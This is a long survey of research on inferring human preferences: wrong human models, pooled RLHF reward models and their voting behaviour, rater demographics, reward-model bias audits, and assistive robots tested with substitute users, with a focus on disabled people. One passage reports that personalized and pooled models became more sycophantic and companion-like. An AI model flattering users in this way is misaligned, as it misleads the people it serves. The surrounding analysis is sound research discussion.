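People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behavior, which do not come from observation alone. An AI system would need such assumptions too. But shared assumptions can be wrong for an unusual person. The strangers who turned Adam's wheelchair around also agreed, because they assumed that nobody in their right mind would cross a road backward.

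### Learning the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a system can learn about people's biases with only a few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the system knows the person's goals in some tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly. Neither set of assumptions rules out every wrong explanation, but each gives the system a starting point for learning the biases.

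They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through small grids. Six were either perfectly rational or had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six had the same traits but also made random mistakes. The table shows the share of the maximum reward a system earned by acting on the rewards it inferred. The figures are averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Method | People without random mistakes | People with random mistakes | All |
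|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume the Boltzmann-rational model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn biases, starting from near-perfect planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Use an exact planning calculation, with no learned biases | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The first four methods used a neural network that only approximates how a person plans. Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation hurt performance more than learning helped it, since the exact calculation earned 98% with a perfectly rational person and the learning methods earned about 87%. Their conclusion holds for people who make no random mistakes. But the exact calculation did so badly with everyone else that it finished well behind both learning methods overall. For a varied population, the results therefore favor learning more than the paper's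 conclusion suggests.

The starting assumptions were essential. When the system had no known goals and did not start by assuming near-perfect planning, it earned only 3% of the maximum reward, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would suggest. The better methods also needed 8,000 demonstrations, far more than one person could comfortably provide, and no real people took part.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) skips the model of how people plan. It trains a system to infer rewards directly from behavior, using tasks whose rewards are known, so the biases don't have to be named in advance. However, if the people in the training data all move and choose in common ways, the system may learn a connection between behavior and reward that fails for someone who does not.

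Many people, such as those who have recently lost their sight or started using an eye-controlled computer, are also still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system can infer while it watches a person learn. If the system assumes only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks toward zero over time, it can learn which option is best for them simply by guessing that their latest choice is their favorite. But no method can reliably learn how much better that option is than the others.

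Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under a stronger assumption, the system can also recover the strengths from how often the person has chosen each option. The assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann-rational model and that their estimates of the rewards become accurate quickly enough. But the calculation uses the person's β, so a system with the wrong value would get the strengths wrong, as in the example of A and B.

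### Do the errors fall on particular groups?

This research studies wrong models in general and does not compare disabled and nondisabled people. No published study appears to have measured errors in reward inference separately for different groups, so the claim that atypical people fare worse is an inference from the theory.

A human model fitted mostly to typical people will probably describe an atypical person's behavior less accurately, so the limit that Hong and colleagues proved will probably be looser for that person. This allows a larger error but does not cause one. If the person differs only in β, the system will still rank their options correctly. The danger is greater for people whose real options or physical control differ from what the model assumes, because these differences can reverse an inferred preference.

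Some evidence suggests that people vary enough for this to matter. In an experiment with 308 students, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that those whose choices were consistent with maximizing a fixed set of preferences tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. Someone who scores lower may want things just as strongly, but a system with one fixed β would infer weaker preferences from their less consistent choices. The experiment did not look at disability.

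Milli and Dragan show that such variation can make a system worse at inferring what people want. They used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and penalized tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. People varied in how much they tried to teach rather than simply play. Milli and Dragan then tested a system designed to learn from teachers on simulated versions of these people. It inferred the right rewards 97% of the time when every simulated person had the same average tendency to teach, but 90% of the time when each had the tendency estimated for a real individual. A system that assumed everyone was simply playing was hardly affected, so a simpler human model can sometimes be safer for a varied population.

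The closest measurement of group differences comes from another task. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested how well AI simulations of individuals predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. When the simulations used only demographic facts, accuracy differed by 1.8 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups, a difference that could be due to chance. When they used interviews with each person, the gap was 3.6 points. But the participants took the survey twice, and the groups also differed by 3.7 points in how consistently they repeated their answers. Much of the gap in the interview-based simulations may therefore come from inconsistent answers, which no simulation could fully predict.

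A direct test of reward inference would need people whose goals the researchers already know. Researchers could adapt Reddy and colleagues' experiment by giving participants with and without motor impairments the same set of targets, hiding the targets from the system, and comparing how often it identifies the right one for each group.

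## Learning one set of preferences from many people

Chatbot developers usually collect choices from hundreds or thousands of people and fit a pooled model, which treats all the choices as if one person had made them. That model shapes the answers everyone gets, including people whose preferences few of the choosers shared.

### From choices to a reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

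1. Developers train a language model on good examples of the task.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person called a rater picks the better one. After many such picks, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the picks.
3. Developers adjust the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with.

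The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and a rationality parameter of 1. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, the best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The third step can turn a majority into near-unanimity. Under the usual objective, the ideal language model multiplies its original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(1.39 / β). In this formula β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, not the rationality parameter of the last section. For a model that was equally likely to give either answer at first:

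| Penalty β | Odds of A to B | Share of users who get A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | About 1 million to 1 | Almost 100% |

### What the 80% leaves out

The gap of 1.39 is the same whether answer B's supporters find A mildly annoying or badly harmful. Suppose A gives each member of the majority a gain of 1 compared with B:

| Effect of A on each minority member | Average effect of giving everyone A |
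|---|---|
| Loss of 0.5 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.7 |
| Loss of 10 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 |

The reward model scores A higher in both cases, although in the second case people would be better off on average with B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

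The example assumes that people always pick the answer that is better for them. If their picks are noisy, the data contain some information about how strongly they feel. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with a rationality parameter of 1, raters would choose A 66% of the time if the minority's loss were 0.5 and 58% if it were 10. But A still wins in both cases, and raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 would barely change the data, because at 10 the minority already picks B nearly every time.

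### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's income or disability. They prove that with hidden context, a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

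Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60% of raters prefer A to it. Without C, A would have won. The pooled result can therefore differ from the majority's preference, and it depends on which other answers developers show raters. Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

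Pooling sometimes finds the answer with the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers correctly if the differences between people act like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer. This might be roughly true of tastes in wording, but it is false for the Pell Grant, where one answer matters a great deal to one group. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average would. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

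Chakraborty and colleagues approach the problem from the side of the group that loses. They compare the language model that pooling produces with the one that would be ideal for a particular group, and prove that the group's loss is at least

K × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and K collects several technical constants. They call this an impossibility result, because one reward cannot be ideal for a group with distinctive preferences. The formula gives a minimum loss, which may be small. It also depends less on size than one might expect. The last factor is 0.8 for a group that makes up 20% of raters and 0.99 for one that makes up 1%, so among small groups, distinctiveness matters more.

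They trained reward models on choices from two groups with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows accuracy on a test with the same mix of people as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, same mix as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
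| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. A developer who looked only at the last column would think it slightly better than the model trained on equal groups. GPT-4 simulated the raters, so the gap might be smaller for real groups, whose preferences overlap more.

### Who the raters are

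In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, and its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75%. This test screens out careless raters, but it can also screen out careful ones with unusual preferences.

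Anthropic's 2022 raters were far from a cross-section of the world's users, although the company did not select them by agreement. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that all were based in the US, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that less is known about the raters behind most other reward models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists raters' demographics among the field's open questions.

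Some newer public datasets come with much better records. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduce one called Community Alignment and compare it with two others:

| | Anthropic's HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
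| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

HH's raters made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's habits could influence the reward model noticeably.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited adults born in 75 countries through an online work platform. The sample skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The survey asked about age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and several other traits, but not about disability. Community Alignment includes a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by disability. Researchers therefore can't use either dataset's demographic records to check whether a reward model predicts disabled people's preferences as well as other people's.

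The choice of raters affects who benefits. Kirk and Whitefield's team simulated small groups of US participants choosing one language model for everybody, then checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Groups of 100 White people made choices that were better for the population as a whole than those of 100 representative people, but worse for people who were not White. A developer aiming for the best average would therefore have picked the all-White group. Even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

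Raters also can't choose an answer they never see. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and found that in 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that reflected traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. When they asked a model to write four answers with deliberately different values, standard training methods learned such preferences much better. The same problem could affect disabled users. If both answers to a question about exercise assume the reader can stand, we learn little from a wheelchair user's choice about what would have helped.

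The paper's best-known figure, that the models' answers match only 41% of human preference scores, is less clear. It comes from a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, but the survey offered hand-picked answers with opposing values. The main analysis also left out every case where someone chose the ordinary answer from a current model, so people who were content with that answer counted for less. Someone who picked at random would also tend to score near the middle of the scale, away from the models. The survey shows that people differ, but not that 59% of them dislike what chatbots write.

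### What audits of reward models found

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives a natural standard for auditing a reward model, which is that it should be equally likely to match the picks of people in every group. Most audits have measured something else, such as whether the model favors stereotypes.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in 2024. In one part, Elle compared the models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. How well the scores matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across all seven (an average rank correlation of 0.67). The best-matched groups included Southerners and people with less formal education. The order was much less consistent among education groups (0.42) and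 ethnic groups (0.30) than among income groups (0.91), so the result for education may not hold for other models.

Elle's audit also covered disability, using BBQ, a set of questions in which a stereotype suggests one answer and the facts support another or leave the matter open. All seven reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women. This is evidence of prejudice about disabled people, which could affect how a chatbot writes about them. BBQ does not measure how well the models predict what disabled users want.

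A good average score can also hide opposite biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, evaluated 27 reward models. The leading models tended to score stereotypes about race and religion lower than the alternatives but stereotypes about gender and occupation higher, and these biases nearly canceled in the overall score. Across 24 of the models, the correlation between ranking higher on a standard benchmark and avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and −0.37 for gender. The stereotype test had no category for disability.

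*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment that kept an answer fixed and changed only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. The reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher, on its own scale, when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. This gap doesn't affect training with GRPO, a common method, because GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, and they all get the same bonus. But the reward model also scored answers higher when they were paired with the version of the prompt they were written for. During training, this encourages the language model to answer differently depending on the group.

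This distinction weakens the evidence from an earlier audit. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave eight reward models genuine research abstracts from eight academic fields and found significant differences in average score between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. Each abstract answered a different prompt, so these differences would also cancel under a method like GRPO. Academic fields are also a poor substitute for demographic groups. The concern is greater for image generators, because a developer may use a reward model to pick the best of several pictures made from one prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that such scores vary with the race and gender of the people shown, so the selection would be skewed.

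### The case for pooling

People agree about much of what makes an answer good. PRISM's participants mostly wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed widely about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected 550 raters' judgments of how to act in everyday situations and found similar tendencies across nationality, age and gender. Where people agree, pooling their data lets each person benefit from the data of the others.

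In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of what separate models would add. They trained one model on the pooled choices of PRISM's raters and another that also learned a short code for each rater, then invited 530 of the original participants back to compare the two models blind.

| Model | Chosen first after one answer | Rating compared with generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
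| Personalized by training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, given a written profile of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooling accounted for most of the improvement, and personal training added only about 1.5 points on average across all participants. That average would be the same if 5% of them gained 20 points each and the rest gained about half a point. Comparing the gains of people with common and rare preferences would show whether personalization helps the people pooling serves worst.

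Another argument for pooling is that each person provides little data. If someone prefers one style of answer 80% of the time, an estimate from 19 comparisons, PRISM's median, has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Using all 27,172 comparisons would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points, but the estimate would describe the average person rather than this one. The personalized model in *PRISM-X* reduces the problem by building each person's code from a shared set of components, so it only has to learn how to mix them. This should work well for people who resemble some blend of the others and less well for anyone else.

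Pooling evidently does not prevent flattery when most raters reward it. In the experiment, the two trained models, taken together, were more sycophantic than the others by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and did more to present themselves as companions. This gives little support to the argument that pooling might also limit flattery, which rests on the concern that a model trained on one person's approval could learn to tell that person whatever they like to hear.

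Privacy is a stronger argument for pooling, because a pooled model needs no profile of its user, whereas a personal one might store or reveal a disability. Participants were fairly comfortable with methods that learn from ratings or stated preferences (an average acceptability of 74 out of 100), but less comfortable with methods that make inferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits (53). A disabled user could therefore reasonably accept a model that learns from their ratings to give shorter answers but object to one that infers a diagnosis.

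Pooling is sometimes defended as a way to average out careless picks, but it does so only if the errors are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent raters leaned in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Replies from personalized and distributional models

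Personalization does not automatically protect minorities. According to *PAFO* (2026), a personalized reward model trained on everyone's data still tends to learn the majority's preferences. The paper proposes training on the full dataset first and then continuing on each minority group's data, which keeps the benefit of shared data but requires group labels during training. Chakraborty and colleagues do without group labels by clustering raters by their choices. They then train a single language model to do as well as possible for whichever cluster it currently serves worst.

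Some evidence suggests that personalized models can serve small groups about as well as large ones. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.3% accuracy on PRISM when every comparison counts equally, and 65.2% when every group of similar users counts equally. Accuracy still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the groups represent types of user rather than disabilities.

Describing the user to the model has worked less well. Elle found that adding demographic descriptions to the prompt did not reliably bring reward models closer to the group described. In *PRISM-X*, the generic model given a profile was rated lowest, but it also gave the shortest answers, which explains much of the low rating. All these tests used models well behind those of late 2026.

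Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In a simulated test, it correctly estimated a wide range for answers that were very good for half of people and worthless for the other half. A developer could examine such answers by hand or have the language model avoid them. The reward model would flag the Pell Grant answer as one that people disagree about, but avoiding that answer would be a mistake.

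Even a distributional model can't recover how much is at stake from a single comparison. In one version, the probability that A beats B depends only on the average gap between their scores divided by the spread. An 80% majority implies a ratio of 0.84, which could mean a gap of 0.84 with a spread of 1 or a gap of 8.4 with a spread of 10. Comparisons with other answers can narrow this down, but only with assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

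Developers could instead ask raters how much better one answer is, as PRISM did with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit, if the ratings measure benefit accurately. But people use sliders differently. If the 80% rate A 5 points above B and the 20% rate it 50 points below, the average difference is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6, so B wins. If the majority marked the same mild preference as 40 points, the average would be +22, and A would win again.

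## Assistants trained and tested with substitute users

An assistance system, such as a robotic wheelchair or a feeding arm, has to estimate what a person wants while helping them, whereas a chatbot's reward model is finished before most people use the chatbot. The system repeatedly updates its estimate of the person's goal from what they do, acts on that estimate, and observes how they respond. Developers often build and test these systems without the people who will depend on them. A student, a volunteer or a computer program stands in for the user, and the system may learn to help that substitute better than the real one.

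### The assistance game

Researchers call the formal version of this loop an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a person and a robot acting in the same environment. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, on what each of them does, and on a quantity θ that represents the person's goals. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, called its belief, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Because the reward is shared, both benefit when the person teaches the robot about θ.

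The human model enters when the robot updates its belief after seeing the person act:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(action | situation, θ)

The last term is the probability that someone with goals θ would act this way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the update depends on the person's entire policy, not only on the action the robot saw. The same push of a joystick indicates different goals when it comes from two people who use joysticks differently.

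In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone considering only their own two items would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Users who act optimally therefore choose items that teach the robot, and the paper warns designers to expect this.

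Suppose someone with arthritis strongly prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9) but can only make staples. They make two staples, and the robot makes 90 more, which are worth 9 to them, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. The robot followed the rules of the game correctly but used the wrong model of the human. Because it produces so much more than the person does, a small error led to a large loss.

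The original solution assumed that the person acts rationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method that also relaxes this assumption. But the robot still needs some model of how people act. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of getting an accurate model as one reason researchers had tried assistance games only on very simple problems.

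### A correction that makes things worse

In an invented case, a man with a tremor wants to drive his wheelchair through the left of two doors. The chair's software assumes that a joystick movement toward one door is four times as likely when the driver wants that door as when he wants the other. His tremor jerks the stick to the right, so the chair begins to turn right. He pulls hard to the left, but the effort sets off a spasm, and his hand rebounds to the right twice.

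| What the joystick does | Odds of right door to left, standard model | Odds of right door to left, model of this driver |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Jerks right | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Moves left as he corrects | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Rebounds right | 4 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Rebounds right again | 16 to 1 | 1 to 16 |

The second model treats the first jerk as uninformative and each rebound as twice as likely when he is fighting to go left. From the same four movements, the standard model assigns a 94% probability to his wanting the right-hand door, while the second assigns 94% to the left. Under the standard model, his attempt to correct the chair has quadrupled the odds in favor of the mistake. If he tries harder, he may produce more rebounds.

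A tremor that moved the hand equally in both directions would do less damage, because the readings would mostly cancel out. Commercial wheelchair controllers can also ignore small movements or smooth the signal, but these settings make fine steering harder and slow the chair's response.

Systems should keep learning from corrections, since this often makes them useful. In *AssistanceZero*, an assistant helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This inference works because players seldom remove a block by accident, and the same assistant might take down a correctly built wall for someone who often does.

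### Who sits in the chair

A developer who tested only with steady-handed drivers would never see the rebounds. In 2025, engineers were testing a wheelchair called CoNav with able-bodied volunteers in the basement corridors of a university building, according to the University of Michigan's *Merging autonomy with manual control for wheelchair users*. The user chooses a path, the chair follows it around obstacles, and the user can take back control at any time. Over many trips, the chair is supposed to learn preferences such as how fast its user likes to pass other people. The team planned to test it with disabled people next.

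This order is reasonable for some faults, since a chair that can't detect a wall will hit it no matter who is sitting in the chair. But engineers learn much less from volunteers about taking back control, which depends on how quickly and precisely someone can use the controls. They also learn much less about trust, because a volunteer can stand up and walk away from a chair that malfunctions.

The larger worry is that tests with the intended users never follow. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) reviewed 87 papers on robots that help disabled people with tasks such as eating, dressing and moving around. All 87 included a user study, but half had no disabled participants. Nearly all the early studies of what people need included disabled participants, but most evaluations of a finished system or component did not. Some papers called these evaluations preliminary,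 but the review found only a few follow-ups with disabled participants.

Older reviews found somewhat higher shares. *A Systematic Review on Existing Measures for the Subjective Assessment*, from 2016, found that 22 of 31 studies of rehabilitation and assistive robots used patients, and *A systematic review of hybrid brain-computer interfaces*, from 2017, found that 16 of 31 studies recruited disabled people. The reviews cover different devices and used different selection criteria, so they don't show that practice has become worse. In human–robot interaction research generally, readers often can't tell who took part. *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?* found that only 150 studies, or 18.1%, reported participants' disability status, and 69 of those gave no details. Thirteen studies deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence.

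*User Involvement in Robotic Wheelchair Development* (Chavarria, Price Torrendell and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23 of 399 records, about 6%, had verifiable involvement of end users. That is not the share of all wheelchair studies, because the search looked for terms such as "user-centered design" and the records included reviews and papers on other devices. Of the 50 papers that passed the first screening, the team rejected 27 because they gave no clear evidence that any disabled user had taken part. Some had relied on able-bodied people, dummies or simulated data, and some counted customizable features as user involvement.

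Even the 23 accepted papers studied a narrow group of people. The most common sample size was 10 or 11. Many participants had used wheelchairs for 16 years or more, men often outnumbered women by two to one, and few participants were elderly. A chair that suits these drivers may not suit an 80-year-old who had a stroke last month. About a third of the papers mixed disabled and able-bodied participants. Delmas and colleagues, for instance, included 2 wheelchair users and 17 able-bodied people, so a reader could learn almost nothing about the wheelchair users from an average over all participants.

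One team defended its sample of ten by citing an older claim that four or five participants reveal 80% of usability problems. This can be true of common problems. If a fault affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of five participants will encounter it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it affects 5% of users, the chance is only 40% even with ten participants, so small samples are most likely to miss the faults that affect unusual people.

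Developers have good reasons for using substitutes. Wheelchair users are hard to recruit in large numbers, caregivers' time is expensive, and it would be wrong to put a disabled person in a chair that has never driven safely with anyone. But recruitment is easier for some devices than researchers tend to assume. In the 2019 paper *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, 15 people with profound motor deficits from across the United States operated a robot in Atlanta over the internet, many of them from home. The team recruited as many participants as its statistical planning called for.

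### Simulated impairments

Some researchers ask non-disabled people to imitate a disability, much as the students in *PMMA* used mobility aids they didn't need. Nanavati and colleagues found studies that used blindfolds, braces and deliberate falls. They accept that this can be a quick way to test a robot, but note that disability scholars consider such simulations problematic. They urge researchers to always test with the intended users as well. A blindfold removes sight without supplying the skills that a blind person has built up over decades, so a robot might seem more helpful than it would be to someone who already gets around well. It also doesn't reproduce the other impairments that some blind people have.

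A computer can simulate both the impairment and the person. *Investigating Learning Assistance by Demonstration for Robotic Wheelchairs* (Schettino, Santos and Mercorelli, 2025) studies a method in which a human helper, ideally someone who knows the driver well, takes over the steering when needed. A neural network learns from these demonstrations how to help that driver. It receives the last two seconds of joystick commands and laser readings of the surroundings, and predicts how the helper would steer.

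The team replaced both people with software. An automatic driver steered toward a series of points, and a "distortion map" changed its commands, for example by pulling the chair to the right whenever the driver tried to go straight. The program also added random noise. The simulated helper used the driver's command from before the distortion.

The table gives average times for a lap of a test course. The last row is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

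| | Driver who overshoots some turns | Driver who pulls to the right |
|---|---|---|
| No impairment | 179 s | 179 s |
| Impairment, no help | 326 s | 299 s |
| Help learned from this driver | 248 s | 253 s |
| Help learned from the other driver | About 441 s | About 392 s |

Help fitted to the right driver recovered 38% to 53% of the lost time. Help fitted to the wrong driver made laps 31% to 36% slower than no help at all, mostly because the software mispredicted where the driver wanted to go and steered into the wrong rooms. The mismatched help still cut the share of time spent recovering from collisions, by 59% for one driver and 42% for the other. Schettino and colleagues explain that the software locates walls from laser readings, which work for any driver, but infers where a driver wants to go from that driver's own joystick commands. This suggests that a wheelchair could use the same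 obstacle avoidance for everyone but would need to learn each person's steering separately.

The paper clearly demonstrates that a mismatched human model can do worse than nothing, but the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about real drivers. The simulated impairments do not copy any actual condition and cannot vary over time the way tremors and fatigue do. The simulated helper also knew exactly what the driver had meant to do, which no caregiver does. A human helper who misread the driver would pass that error on to the software. The paper presents the simulator as a way to find unsafe behavior before testing with people, not as a replacement for those tests.

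### Strangers in the kitchen

The best-studied substitute users come from a cooking game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of *Overcooked* in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate. The cooks share a score, so each has to anticipate the other.

The usual way to train a game-playing program was self-play, in which it practices with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin a plan that depended on the partner doing something else. In a cooking game, Carroll and colleagues saw programs that acted as if everyone would walk around the kitchen in the same direction. These programs kept colliding with human players until the human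 gave way. Others waited at one pot for soup while their partner filled the other.

As an alternative, the team recorded pairs of people playing, trained a simple imitation of them, and trained a program to cooperate with the imitation. In a test with 60 people, this program scored higher than the self-play programs in three of the five kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The imitation was far from perfect and played very poorly in two kitchens, but it was still more useful than assuming that people behave like the program.

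However, the team discarded recorded games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone, leaving 12 to 17 games per kitchen. Like the discarding of slow answers in other experiments, this could remove pairs in which one player was slow with the keys, and the finished program had no practice with players removed this way.

Later researchers tried to prepare programs for a wider range of partners. One popular method trains a program with many other programs, including early versions of them that play badly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can fail when a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup. The program ignores the tomatoes and adds onions, producing a worthless mixture. Its practice partners had differed in skill and habits, but all had been trained to get the highest score. The paper proposes adding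 partners with other preferences.

Half-trained partners are imperfect stand-ins for disabled players because they play badly for lack of training. A person who uses a single switch may know exactly what to do but take three seconds to do it. An assistant that treats this person as a beginner could take over work they had planned to do themselves.

Trained programs can also fail with partners who are only slightly unusual. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people put plates on several counters, programs from the 2019 project stood in corners or picked up and put down the same onion, even in the simplest kitchen. Newer programs cope better. The one in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) estimates its partner's type and adjusts during the game, though the paper claims this only for new partners "in a similar strategy space". In *Shaping Zero-Shot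 Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), training with a variety of imperfect partners helped in games with 40 real people, but teams that included a person generally scored lower than teams of two programs.

The most recent of these methods varies the kitchen as well as the partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, note that researchers have written more than 700 papers on cooperation in *Overcooked*, nearly all of them about new partners in a familiar kitchen. Their program trained in randomly generated kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, which requires predicting the partner. In games with 73 people, it outscored five other methods in two kitchens it had never seen, even though four of the five had trained in them. Players also rated it the most adaptable. This is good evidence that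 practice with artificial partners can carry over to real people. But the results are averages over players recruited online for a fast game, so they can't show whether the program adapts equally well to someone who plays very differently.

### How good does the substitute have to be?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several substitute users for their Minecraft assistant. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and checked how well each substitute predicted these people's actions and matched their speed. In the table, lower prediction error is better.

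| Substitute | Prediction error | Share of house built in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to build well | 12.23 | 96% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The substitute trained only to build well was much faster than the real players and predicted their actions poorly. The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated, so it built much too slowly. Adding planning to the imitator brought its speed close to the real players' and made its predictions only slightly worse. A developer who judged the substitutes by prediction alone would have chosen the imitator without planning.

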